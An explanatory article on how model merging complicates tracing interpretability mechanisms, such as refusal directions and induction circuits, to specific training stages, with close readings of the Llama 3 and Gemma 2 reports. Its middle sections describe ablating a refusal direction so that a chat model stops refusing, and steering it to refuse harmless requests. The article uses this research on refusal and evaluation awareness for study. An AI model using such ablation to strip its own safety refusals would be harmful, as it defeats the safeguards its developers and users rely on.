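# Model merging and the attribution of chat-model mechanisms to training stages

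## How chat models are trained, saved and taken apart

Model merging combines the weights of two or more trained copies of a neural network into one set, most simply by averaging each weight across the copies. Developers of chat models often do this before a release, as Meta did with Llama 3 and Google with Gemma 2. Interpretability researchers look inside finished models for the parts responsible for a behaviour, and many also want to know which phase of training created those parts. Merging makes this harder to establish, because the published weights may be a blend that no single phase of training produced.

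### From base model to chat model

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The weights are the adjustable numbers in that computation. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion of them, according to Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Training changes the weights in a long series of small updates, each of which should make the model slightly better at some objective on a batch of examples.

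Pre-training teaches the model to predict the next token, using batches drawn from an enormous body of text (15.6 trillion tokens for that Llama model). The result is a base model, which encodes a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of the same Llama model produces George W. Bush, continues with the governor of Florida and John McCain, and a few sentences later describes the calendar for 2009.

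Post-training makes the base model behave like an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model on prompts paired with good answers. The model learns to predict those answers token by token, so the objective is close to that of pre-training and the main difference is the data. According to Lambert, SFT mostly teaches format and the basics of following instructions.

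The next stage in most recipes is preference optimization, which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one labeled. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these comparisons to train a separate reward model that scores answers. The chat model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the chat model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the weights to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. Many recent recipes add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which bases the reward on a check of the answer itself, such as whether a mathematical result is correct.

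Each of these is a training stage, a part of the recipe with its own objective and data. A stage can occur more than once. For example, Meta post-trained Llama 3 in several rounds, each with SFT followed by DPO, so "the SFT stage" is a slightly imprecise term for that model.

### Checkpoints and runs

A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at one point in training. A run is one continuous execution of training from a given starting checkpoint, with fixed data and settings. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes an example sequence of runs with OLMo 2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2). The study follows AI2's published settings for mid-training, a shorter continuation of pre-training on selected data.

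| Stage | Starting checkpoint | New checkpoint every |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-training | AI2's pre-training endpoint, at update 1,907,359 | 1,000 updates |
| SFT | end of mid-training | 1,000 updates |
| DPO | final SFT model | 500 updates |
| RLVR, first part | final DPO model | 200 steps |
| RLVR, second part | final model of the first RLVR part | 200 steps |

In the simplest case, each run starts from the last checkpoint of the one before, so anyone with the saved files can trace the finished model back to the base model without a gap. If a property is absent at the end of SFT and present at the end of DPO, it appeared during the DPO run, and checkpoints 500 updates apart narrow down when.

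In larger projects, a single training stage can include several runs. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI2 did SFT for its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. AI2 ran four training runs in parallel for 36 hours, each with a different learning rate (the setting that controls the size of the updates), then spent about 12 hours on evaluation, merging and checkpoint confirmation. Evidence about what one of these runs did may not support a claim about what the whole SFT stage did to the model, or the reverse.

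Outsiders can examine such details for Olmo 3 because AI2 publishes its intermediate checkpoints and data. For most open-weight models, the developer publishes only the finished checkpoints, typically a base model and a chat model.

### Features: the refusal direction

After training, a model's weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, but its activations change. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes as it processes a text, and interpretability researchers mostly measure these. In a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, each token position has a list of several thousand numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to these numbers. Training and merging both change weights, so they affect activations only indirectly.

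Each number in the list usually stands for more than one thing, because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are particular combinations of many numbers. Here, a feature is a direction in a model's activations that stands for a recognizable property of the input or output. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), uses the word more broadly, for any geometric structure in activation space. It adds the useful condition that a feature's activation must both help to predict the property and have a causal effect on behaviour that involves it.

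The refusal direction is a well-studied example. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, took 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones, ran a chat model on both sets, and averaged the activations within each set. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful average gives a vector:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

They computed one such vector at every layer for each token position between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer. They tested these candidates on held-out prompts and kept the one that best stopped refusals when removed and caused them when added, while changing the rest of the model's behaviour little. They found a usable direction in all 13 chat models they tried, the largest with 72 billion parameters. When they added the vector to a Gemma model's activations, the model declined to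 list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

The idea of a single refusal direction is a simplification, though. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal and reports geometrically distinct directions for them, with safety refusals closer to one another than to other kinds, such as refusals over a missing capability. Barez and colleagues similarly note that a direction that steers refusal may be only one of several representations of refusal in the model. A search that finds no refusal direction therefore shows only that the method used found none on the prompts tested.

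### Circuits: completing a repeated pattern

A circuit is a set of model components and connections that together carry out an identifiable computation. The components are often attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information from earlier token positions to later ones. For example, one circuit of two heads continues repeated sequences. Given A B C A B, it raises the probability that the next token will be C.

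Suppose the token B is followed by C, and B later appears again. A head in an early layer, the previous-token head, copies information about each token into the next position, so the position of C also holds information about B. At the second B, a head in a later layer, the induction head, attends to positions that hold this information, which include C's, and makes C more likely as the next token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports that induction heads occur in attention-only models with two layers but not in those with one. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that the positions of C and the second B initially have no information in common, so one layer has to create the link before another can use it.

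An attribution claim can be about the origin of a feature or a circuit, and "mechanism" here means either one.

### Ablation and patching

A researcher who has found a candidate mechanism still has to show that the model uses it, because a direction can correlate perfectly with refusal without influencing it.

Ablation is the direct test: remove the thing and see what breaks. For a feature, Arditi and colleagues delete the component of every activation x that lies along the direction,

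x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

where r̂ is the vector r scaled to length one. For an attention head, the simplest method sets its output to zero. Any damage to a network may hurt performance, so a good ablation comes with a control. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) has a clean one. Zeroing all the induction heads pushed models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters down to chance on a sequence-prediction task, and severely hurt a 3-billion-parameter model without taking it all the way to chance. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen other heads did little or nothing.

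An activation usually carries several kinds of information, and zeroing it removes them all. Activation patching instead replaces activations with those from a different prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and overwrites the activations of a chosen part with the saved ones. If the answer moves from Rome toward Paris, that part carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Both prompts are in English and about location, so the patch leaves that information unchanged.

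The direction of the patch determines what it tests. Suppose one prompt produces the behaviour of interest and a corrupted version does not. Copying a component's activations from the corrupted run into the good run tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour, while copying them the other way tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. If the behaviour needs two components working together, corrupting either one destroys it, but restoring only one does not bring it back.

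Ablation can also make a mechanism look much less important than it is in normal operation, because some networks have backup components that take over when the usual ones fail. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case where the backup made up for about 70 percent of the lost effect.

Each of these tests applies to a single checkpoint. A successful ablation shows what a mechanism does in that checkpoint, but not how training produced it.

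### The problem, and what "confound" means

Suppose a researcher downloads a chat model and its base model and computes refusal directions in both. Ablating the direction stops refusals in the chat model, but no candidate direction has any effect in the base model. The developer's documentation lists SFT followed by preference optimization. The researcher knows that the preference data contained many harmful requests, and so concludes that preference optimization created the direction.

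That conclusion is premature, because SFT lies between the two models. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) tested a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model at successive points in its post-training and found no working refusal direction in the base model but found one after SFT. Ablation had a larger effect in the DPO and later checkpoints, so later training may well have mattered too. Labunets declines to attribute a causal effect to any single stage, because the checkpoints differ in objective, data and training history at once.

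If a released model is a merge, comparing it with an SFT checkpoint may not show which training stage produced a feature. Suppose the researcher in the example also obtains an SFT checkpoint and finds no working direction there either, but the released model is an average of several runs, one of which started from a different SFT run whose data contained thousands of refusals. The refusal feature could have entered the release through that run. The researcher would then see the same results (no feature in the base model or the SFT checkpoint, and a clear one in the chat model) even if preference optimization had contributed nothing to it.

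The averaging is a confound, used here to mean an unobserved step that could produce the same observation without the credited cause. This is slightly looser than the usual statistical sense, a variable that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. Preference optimization may still have created the feature, but comparing the checkpoints no longer helps distinguish its effect from that of the averaging.

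Merging is one of several confounds. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared three versions of Llama 3.1 8B on harmful prompts. The base model refused 21 percent of them, an SFT model 99 percent and Meta's Instruct model 98 percent. Ablating the Instruct model's own refusal direction cut its refusal rate to 1 percent, while ablating the base model's direction in the Instruct model left the rate at 95 percent. This is good evidence that post-training changed how the model handles refusal, but poor evidence about Meta's SFT stage, because the SFT model is Tülu 3, a separate fine-tune of the same base model on different data.

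Comparing checkpoints from successive training stages can mislead even when their lineage is correct. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) follows six branches of a model trained on different data in the final part of pre-training. After SFT, the six were within a few points of one another on refusal, general capability and instruction following, and no branch differed significantly from the safety branch in overall refusal. After the same DPO recipe, their behavior diverged, and the safety branch refused harmful requests most consistently. Anyone who compared only that branch's checkpoints before and after DPO would credit DPO with the whole increase in refusal of harmful requests, although part of the explanation lies in its pre-training data.

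## What it means to trace a mechanism to a training stage

The sentence "DPO produced this feature" can mean that the feature first appeared during DPO, that it grew a lot during DPO, that the finished model would lack it without DPO, or that DPO accounts for some fraction of it. These claims need different evidence, and it is easy to collect evidence for one and then state another.

### Four senses of attribution

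A mechanism's first appearance is the earliest checkpoint at which researchers can detect it. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for circuits at 154 pre-training checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models. One task was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The attention heads that copy the right name emerged after about 2 to 8 billion of the 300 billion training tokens. Later in training, the heads carrying out the algorithm sometimes changed, but the algorithm stayed the same. The date of first appearance therefore depends on what counts as the same circuit, because an algorithm may be much older than the set of heads that now carries it out.

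Features raise the same difficulty. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares a direction related to evaluation awareness across the training stages of Olmo models. The directions after SFT, after DPO and in the final reasoning model are almost identical, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). Their similarity to the base model's direction is 0.72 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 in the 32-billion-parameter model. The paper concludes that post-training stabilized a direction the base model already had. This is reasonable, since two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would have a similarity near zero. But a similarity of 0.72 corresponds to an angle of about 44 degrees, and a researcher with a stricter standard of sameness would date the direction to SFT.

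The difference for a training stage is the change in a mechanism's strength between the checkpoints before and after it, m(θ_after) − m(θ_before), where m(θ) is the measured strength in a model with weights θ. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured this difference for a behaviour, the variety in meaning among 16 answers to the same prompt. In the Olmo 3 models that reason before answering, SFT removed 62 percent of the base model's diversity, DPO removed another 4 percentage points, and reinforcement learning restored 4. In the Instruct models, which answer directly, the same stages removed 38, 23 and 5 points.

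The figure of 38 is misleading if read as the effect of Instruct SFT. AI2 started that run from the reasoning model's SFT checkpoint, which retained only 38 percent of the base model's diversity, and the run raised this to 62 percent. Instruct SFT therefore recovered part of the loss, as Karouzos and colleagues note. Measuring a stage's effect by comparing checkpoints depends on choosing the right "before" checkpoint.

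Tracing a mechanism to a training stage also depends on how researchers measure it. They often use a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from the model's activations. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) applied two kinds of probe to OLMo 2 through post-training. The accuracy of a probe fitted once changed differently from that of a probe refitted at every checkpoint. A drop in the fixed probe's accuracy may only mean that the model now represents the property differently.

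The counterfactual sense asks whether the final model would have the mechanism if the developer had skipped the stage. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, define the effect of a stage S as

τ_S = γ(θ_final) − γ(θ_final without S)

where γ is any measure of the model's behaviour. To get the true value, they retrain the model with the stage left out, so that the next stage starts from the checkpoint before the gap. They also give an estimate that avoids retraining. In theory it is least reliable for early stages, because small differences compound over the remaining updates. The experiments only partly fit this. On a dataset of face images, the correlation between estimate and retraining rose from 0.55 for the first stage to 0.84 for the third, but on chest X-rays it was 0.93 for the first and 0.74 for the third. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the method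 can scale to large models.

A mechanism can change greatly during a training stage without counterfactually depending on that stage. Suppose SFT creates a refusal direction that DPO would otherwise have created. Skipping SFT then changes nothing in the final model, even though SFT is the actual source of the direction. Philosophers call this preemption. In the standard example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), one assassin shoots a dictator while a second holds fire but would have shot if the first had not. The first assassin caused the death, although the dictator would have died anyway.

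Share is the fraction of the mechanism that each stage or parent contributes. It is the most demanding sense of tracing, and often there is no correct fraction. Lewontin (2006, first published in 1974), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, explains why with the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, counting each man's bricks measures his contribution, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it is absurd to compare the volumes of mortar and brick.

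Training stages can interact. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on survey answers with a known mix of two groups' opinions, and measured how much each model exaggerated the imbalance. Of the five training sequences tested, SFT followed by DPO and then GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, exaggerated it least. When GRPO came before DPO, the exaggeration remained strong. GRPO has no fixed share of the result because its contribution depends on the stages before it.

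### The usual argument, premise by premise

An argument that credits a stage with a mechanism usually has this form:

1. The mechanism is in the chat model and not in the base model.
2. Post-training made every difference between the two models' weights.
3. Post-training was a chain, in which each stage started from the weights where the last one ended.
4. The stage in which the mechanism changed most is its origin.

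Premise 1 is an empirical claim that a method can easily get wrong. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined the crosscoder, a popular tool for comparing two models that learns one dictionary of features from the activations of both. The dictionary holds two versions of each feature, one per model, and a feature counts as exclusive to the chat model if its base version has zero length. But the usual training objective penalizes length, so it can shrink a weak base version to zero even though the base model has the feature. The crosscoder can also reconstruct the same content in the base model from other features. In Gemma 2 2B, most of the features that looked exclusive to the chat model had one of these problems. A different training objective largely avoided them and still found chat-specific features, some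 related to refusal, so premise 1 is sometimes true.

Premise 2 is the safest, provided that the published base model really is the checkpoint from which post-training started. It also survives merging. If a merge gives each parent θ_i a coefficient w_i, the coefficients sum to one, and every parent descends from the base model θ_0, then

θ_merge − θ_0 = Σ w_i (θ_i − θ_0)

and every term on the right comes from post-training. The premise concerns weights, though. A small weight change may switch on machinery that pre-training built, in which case the base model supplied most of the mechanism and post-training supplied the trigger.

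Premise 4 is false as a general rule, even without a merge. The evaluation-awareness direction changed most during SFT, although it was arguably there before. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) follows behaviours that Tülu 3 picked up from its SFT data. These behaviours generally persisted through DPO and reinforcement learning, but they sometimes grew and sometimes shrank, in ways the researchers could not predict. A behaviour that began in SFT could therefore grow most during DPO. Liu and colleagues used five sequences of stages because one sequence cannot separate the effect of a stage from what was already in the model.

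Retraining experiments can fill this gap. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a test in which researchers add a vector for a concept, such as bread, to a model's activations and ask whether the model detects an injected thought. The score is the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms. For OLMo 3.1 32B, it was −11.5 points after SFT and +9.8 after DPO. These scores alone show only that the two checkpoints differ and that the ability first appears after DPO. The researchers then applied DPO directly to the base model, without SFT, and the score was +8.4. When they instead continued SFT on only the preferred answers from the preference pairs, it was −13.5. So DPO can produce the ability without SFT, but more SFT on the preferred answers does not. These were small retraining runs with 5,000 preference pairs, not reruns of AI2's recipe, but they are much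 better evidence for crediting DPO than the checkpoints alone.

### From a chain to a graph

Premise 3 is the one that merging breaks. In a chain with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, the total weight change is exactly the sum of the stage changes:

θ_RL − θ_0 = (θ_SFT − θ_0) + (θ_DPO − θ_SFT) + (θ_RL − θ_DPO)

The intermediate models cancel. The same holds for the measured strength m, so the stage differences always add up to the total difference between chat and base. This accounting doesn't show what would have happened without a stage, but there is only one way to do it.

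Methods for reconstructing model lineages often assume such a history. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) explicitly assumes that every model except the root has exactly one parent and that no intermediate model is missing. A merged model, however, has at least two parents. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) uses a more general structure, a directed acyclic graph. Each arrow is an operation that turns one model's weights into another's, such as fine-tuning or merging, and no path leads back to its start. Several arrows can point to the same model, so it can have several paths from the base.

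Suppose a developer trains two SFT models, s₁ and s₂, from the base model, then trains a DPO model from each, d₁ and d₂, and releases the average of d₁ and d₂. The weights still add up, with a factor of one half on each path:

θ_merge − θ_0 = ½[(s₁ − θ_0) + (d₁ − s₁)] + ½[(s₂ − θ_0) + (d₂ − s₂)]

But there is no longer a single model "before DPO". A researcher who has only s₁ and subtracts it from the release gets

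θ_merge − s₁ = ½(d₁ − s₁) + ½(d₂ − s₂) + ½(s₂ − s₁)

The last term is half the difference between the two SFT models and does not depend on DPO. The refusal feature in the earlier example could enter the release through this term, which does not exist in a chain.

Because neural networks are nonlinear, a mechanism's strength in the merged model, m(θ_merge), is generally not the average of its strengths in the two models that were merged, m(d₁) and m(d₂). This can happen even in a very small network. When it does, averaging the stage differences along the two paths does not give the difference in strength between the release and the base model.

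### Three kinds of merge

How badly premise 3 fails depends on where the parents sit in the graph.

In a within-stage merge, all the parents come from the same training stage. Rewarded soups are an example, which *LiNeS* (2024) describes. Developers start two reinforcement-learning runs from one SFT model, each with a different reward, and combine the results:

θ = θ_SFT + λτ₁ + (1 − λ)τ₂

Here τ₁ and τ₂ are the weight changes from the two runs, and λ is between 0 and 1. The training stages follow one sequence until the two runs split, so subtracting the SFT model leaves only changes from reinforcement learning. Averaging successive checkpoints from one run complicates attribution even less, because all the changes since the start of that run come from training on one dataset.

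A cross-stage merge has parents from different stages, such as an SFT checkpoint averaged with a DPO checkpoint. If the DPO run began from a different SFT model, the merge contains SFT changes that the DPO model never had. Comparing the merge with either parent then mixes the effects of the two stages, and a researcher needs the whole lineage graph to separate them.

Interpolation toward the starting point averages a trained model with the checkpoint from which its training began. It is technically a cross-stage merge, but no additional training enters through the second parent. The formula

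θ = (1 − α)θ_start + αθ_tuned = θ_start + α(θ_tuned − θ_start)

only scales down one set of changes. The origin of a new mechanism stays the same, while its strength may fall. *CFA* (2026) reports that when a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model learned a navigation task, moving its weights back toward the base model eroded the new ability. The starting point can also be a chat model. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) covers averaging an aligned model with a version of it that had further fine-tuning, which moves the weights back toward the results of earlier post-training.

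Interpolation can also happen between rounds of training. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes a scheme in which each round of RLHF starts from a mix of the previous round's starting and final weights, with a coefficient η on the final weights. The finished checkpoint therefore includes all of the last round's weight change but only a fraction η of each earlier round's. It does not look like a merge because it comes straight out of a training run. However, its history is a chain, with each round starting from the previous round's final weights, only if η is 1.

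### A mechanism in all, one or none of the parents

For example, two DPO runs, A and B, might start from the same SFT checkpoint, which lacks the mechanism. The released model averages their weights and has the mechanism. Under each sense of attribution, the answer depends on whether A, B, both or neither also has it.

| Sense | In both A and B | In A only | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| First appearance | during each DPO run | during run A | at the merge |
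| Difference | a rise in both runs | a rise in A, possibly smaller in the release | no detectable rise until the merge |
| Counterfactual, leaving out one run | the mechanism stays | it goes with A and stays without B | it goes whichever run is left out |
| Share | half each, if the runs are alike | all to A, unless it relies on B's changes | no unique division |

When both parents have the mechanism, the counterfactual test attributes it to neither run. Leaving out A gives B, which has the mechanism, and leaving out B gives A, which has it too. But leaving out both gives the SFT model, which lacks it, so the test does attribute the mechanism to the DPO stage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes such overdetermination from preemption because both processes run to completion. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024) gives an example from image generation, using an ensemble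 whose parts were trained on different data sources. Researchers could remove a source by switching off its part, and they found images that they could not attribute to any single source. They removed only one source at a time, so the experiment does not show which combinations mattered.

"Leaving out a run" is ambiguous. If B replaces A in the average, the release is B. If the SFT checkpoint replaces A, the release keeps only half of B's changes, and the mechanism may become too weak to detect, which would make each run look necessary. Leave-one-out tests on merges therefore have to specify the replacement, as do methods such as Shapley values, which divide credit by averaging over many combinations.

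A mechanism found only in run A is the easiest to attribute to a run, but its absence from run B weakens the claim that the DPO stage produced it. B also used DPO, so something particular to A, such as its data or random seed, must have mattered. It is then true that DPO produced the mechanism only in the sense that A was a DPO run.

A merged model might have a mechanism that neither parent has. If run A strengthened a previous-token head and run B strengthened the induction head that depends on it, both parents might lack a working circuit while their average has enough of both heads for one. Leaving out either run would remove the circuit, so by the counterfactual test each run would get full credit. As with Lewontin's bricklayer and mortar mixer, the credit can't be divided between them. By first appearance, the circuit clearly comes from the merge, but a merge has no training data or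 objective to explain what the circuit is for.

### How much a within-stage merge leaves standing

A defender of stage attribution could reply that none of this matters if all the parents are SFT runs from the same base model. They would argue that SFT produced the mechanism, whatever the averaging did, because every weight change in every parent came from SFT.

This reply is correct for the SFT stage as a whole. The formula for premise 2 contains only SFT changes, and without SFT the merge would only average copies of the base model. Even a mechanism absent from every parent depends on SFT, though it also depends on the merge. But the reply holds only if all the parents share a starting point and "SFT" means one stage. In a recipe with several rounds of SFT and DPO, like that of Llama 3, a second-round SFT checkpoint has already been through DPO, so averaging it with a first-round SFT checkpoint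 is not really a within-stage merge.

The reply does not extend to individual runs or datasets. If one SFT run used refusal data and another used mathematics data, comparing the average of the two resulting models with the base model cannot show which run a feature came from. Attributing a refusal feature to the refusal data is a plausible guess based on the feature's subject.

The introspection experiments show that, even without a merge, a mechanism can be traceable to a training stage but not to any one domain of its data. Leaving out any one domain of the preference data kept the score between +8.3 and +14.2, and training on any single domain gave between +3.8 and +14.9, so every domain was sufficient and none was necessary. Reversing the preferences gave −21.8. The effect can therefore be credited to the comparison between better and worse answers, but not to any particular subject matter.

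Methods for tracing behaviour to training examples have a related limit. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* that influence functions, which are commonly used to estimate the effect of removing an example, do not account for training in several stages. Methods that follow the sequence of updates can account for these stages, but Zhang and colleagues, for instance, assume a record of one training trajectory. For a merge of several runs, a researcher would need a record of each run and the formula used to combine them.

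### Descent through weights and through data

All the arrows so far carry weights from one model to another. Horwitz and colleagues point out that a model inherits its ancestors' training data, in the sense that the data shaped the weights it started from. But a model can also influence another without passing on any weights, by generating its training data. AI2's SFT data for the Olmo 3 reasoning models, for example, consisted of reasoning generated by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, neither of which is an ancestor of Olmo 3 by weights.

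Liu and colleagues tested whether preferences can pass between models this way. They took pairs of Llama 3.1 8B models with opposite leanings and had each answer 5,000 questions from an ordinary task, such as grade-school mathematics. They then trained smaller models, including some from the Qwen and OLMo families, on the answers. In every combination of teacher, task and student they tried, the students' leanings differed in the same direction as their teachers'. The experiment measured answers to survey questions, so it does not show that the students acquired the same internal mechanism.

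Some attributions still hold when a student model is trained on a teacher's outputs. If the student picks up a preference during SFT, SFT is still where that preference first appeared in the student. But the counterfactual claim now also depends on the teacher's training, since different post-training for the teacher would have left the student with a different preference.

The parents of a merge are not independent if one of them wrote training data for the other. Suppose a developer trains model A, uses it to write the training data for model B, and averages the two. A researcher who leaves A out of the average and still finds the mechanism could conclude that A was unnecessary. But B may have the mechanism only because A wrote its data, and nothing in the two models' weights would record that dependence.

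## What the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 reports disclose about merging

A few sentences in the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 technical reports are the main public evidence of where each merge's parent models fall in the training sequence, and some of these sentences are ambiguous.

### Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes two kinds of averaging. The first comes at the end of pre-training, in a phase called annealing, when Meta lowered the learning rate to zero and used more data of very high quality. Meta averaged checkpoints from this phase to produce the published base model. This is plain checkpoint averaging, because the checkpoints are successive ones from a single run.

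It is unclear how much training the average covers. Meta says the annealing phase lasted 40 million tokens, but for most of pre-training each batch held 16 million. At that batch size, the phase would last only two or three updates, leaving almost no checkpoints to average. The figure may be a mistake for 40 billion, the length of the annealing runs that Meta used to test the value of small datasets.

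The second kind of averaging took place in post-training, and Meta describes it in one sentence. At each reward-model, SFT or DPO stage, Meta averaged models from experiments with "various versions of data or hyperparameters" (training settings such as the learning rate). This probably means that Meta merged models within each stage, averaging several SFT runs, training several DPO runs from the result, and then averaging those.

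Meta does not say that the DPO runs shared a starting point. If each DPO run continued from its own SFT run, as in the two-path example above, some of the apparent effect of DPO would come from differences between the SFT models.

Meta says its account of post-training applies to the 405-billion-parameter model unless otherwise noted. Interpretability researchers often work with the 8-billion-parameter model, as Du and colleagues did in their comparison of refusal directions. Meta probably averaged runs for that model too, but the report's sentence about averaging does not establish this.

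### Six rounds, and what passed between them

Meta ran six rounds of reward modeling, SFT and DPO, in that order. In each round it collected new human preferences and new SFT data, including synthetic examples sampled from the latest models. A model in this process can therefore descend from an earlier one through its weights or through its training data, and a descent graph needs a separate kind of arrow for each.

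| From | To | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| Annealing checkpoints | Base model | Weights, averaged |
| Base model | Reward-model runs and SFT runs | Weights |
| Reward-model runs | Reward model | Weights, averaged |
| SFT runs | SFT model | Weights, averaged |
| SFT model | DPO runs | Weights |
| DPO runs of the last round | Released chat model | Weights, averaged |
| Reward model | SFT runs | Data: choice of answers |
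| Chat models of earlier rounds | Training in later rounds | Data: answers and preference pairs |
| Code and multilingual experts | Training in later rounds | Data: answers and annotations |
| 405B model | 8B and 70B models | Data: synthetic examples |
| Llama 2 chat model | Base model | Data: quality labels for web pages |

The table assumes that every round started again from the base model. Meta's description of SFT supports this, since it describes fine-tuning the pre-trained language model and gives no other starting point. A passage on coding data describes each round as "building on the previous one", but its example is an improved model that generates better training data for the next round, which is compatible with restarting from the base model.

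If the rounds did start afresh, the released model's weights come from one round of SFT and one of DPO. A last-round SFT checkpoint would then not have been through DPO, and the earlier warning about mixing SFT checkpoints from different rounds would matter much less. If each round continued from the previous round's weights, the released model went through six rounds of SFT and DPO, and "the SFT stage" refers to six separate periods of training.

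Even with fresh starts, the earlier rounds complicate attribution, because each round's chat model generates training data for the next. Suppose DPO in the fifth round trained the model to decline requests in a particular way. The answers that Meta sampled from that model for the sixth round's SFT data could train the next model to do the same, and a researcher with only the sixth round's checkpoints would see the behavior appear during SFT.

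The averaged reward model also influenced the chat model only through its training data. For each prompt, Meta typically sampled 10 to 30 answers from a recent chat model and used the reward model to pick the best one for SFT. It also used reward scores to help filter training examples. Meta tried PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains a model directly against reward scores, but chose DPO, which needs no reward model. Averaging the reward models could therefore change which answers the chat model learned from, but could not put a reward model's features into the chat model's weights.

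Meta used its two expert models in a similar way. It branched the code expert off the main pre-training run, trained it on a trillion tokens of mostly code, and gave it its own post-training. Llama 3 and this expert then generated synthetic coding dialogues, and Meta used more than 2.7 million such examples in SFT. The multilingual expert helped collect annotations until pre-training was complete, so some of the post-training data is older than the finished base model. Meta describes both experts as sources of data and does not mention merging their weights into the released models.

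Merging therefore does not undermine claims about Llama 3's post-training as a whole, provided that the averaged runs started from the published base model. Attributing a mechanism to SFT or DPO is reasonable in principle if Meta averaged within each stage and started all DPO runs from the same SFT model, but outsiders cannot make the comparison without that SFT model. Claims about a particular dataset are the weakest, because Meta says the averaged runs could differ in their data.

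### Gemma 2: two sentences, three readings

Google post-trained Gemma 2 in two phases, SFT and then RLHF. *Gemma 2* (2024) describes merging twice within a few paragraphs. After introducing the two phases, it reports that Google averaged "the models obtained after each phase". Under the heading "Model merging", it reports that Google averaged models "obtained by running our pipeline with different hyperparameters".

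The second statement was originally less specific. The first version of *Gemma 2* (2024), dated 27 June, refers to "models from experiments run with different hyperparameters". An experiment could be one SFT run or one RLHF run. The later word, "pipeline", sounds more like the whole sequence, although it could also mean the procedure for a single phase.

On one reading, Google merged within each phase. It trained several SFT models with different settings, averaged them, started several RLHF runs from the average, and averaged the resulting models. The two phases would still form a chain of averaged models, as in the natural reading of Llama 3. Subtracting the averaged SFT model from the released model would leave only the changes made during RLHF.

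A second reading is that Google averaged the SFT model with the RLHF model. Because RLHF started from the SFT model, this average would keep all of the SFT change and scale down the RLHF change. RLHF could then look less important than it was in training.

On the third reading, Google ran the whole sequence several times and averaged the final models. This is the two-path example with RLHF in place of DPO. The SFT models may differ only slightly in this case, because Google mentions varying only the hyperparameters, whereas Meta also varied the data.

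The later version's wording best fits the whole-pipeline reading, but for merging Google cites *WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024), a procedure that merges separately trained RLHF models and then moves the result part of the way back toward their common starting point. That would combine the first two readings. Google does not say that it followed the procedure exactly, and may have cited the paper only for the general idea of merging.

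Under all three readings, researchers can credit a new feature in the chat model to post-training as a whole, again assuming that every run began from the published base model. From Google's description alone, they cannot safely trace the chat-specific features that Minder and colleagues found in Gemma 2 2B to a particular stage of post-training. To show that RLHF in particular produced one of these features, they would need the SFT model or models and would need to know which reading is correct.

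A claim about which data produced a mechanism may be easier to support for Gemma 2 than for Llama 3. If the runs differed only in hyperparameters, every parent model saw the same SFT and preference data. Identifying the dataset responsible for a refusal feature would then depend little on which parent contributed it. Separating the effects of different examples within the shared data would still require an experiment.

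Other models also influenced Gemma 2 without contributing weights. A larger teacher model wrote most of the SFT answers, and Google trained the 2- and 9-billion-parameter base models to reproduce a larger model's next-token probabilities. The reward model was about ten times the size of the chat model it was used to train. Their weight matrices would not match, so the two models could not have been averaged directly.

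### What an outsider would need

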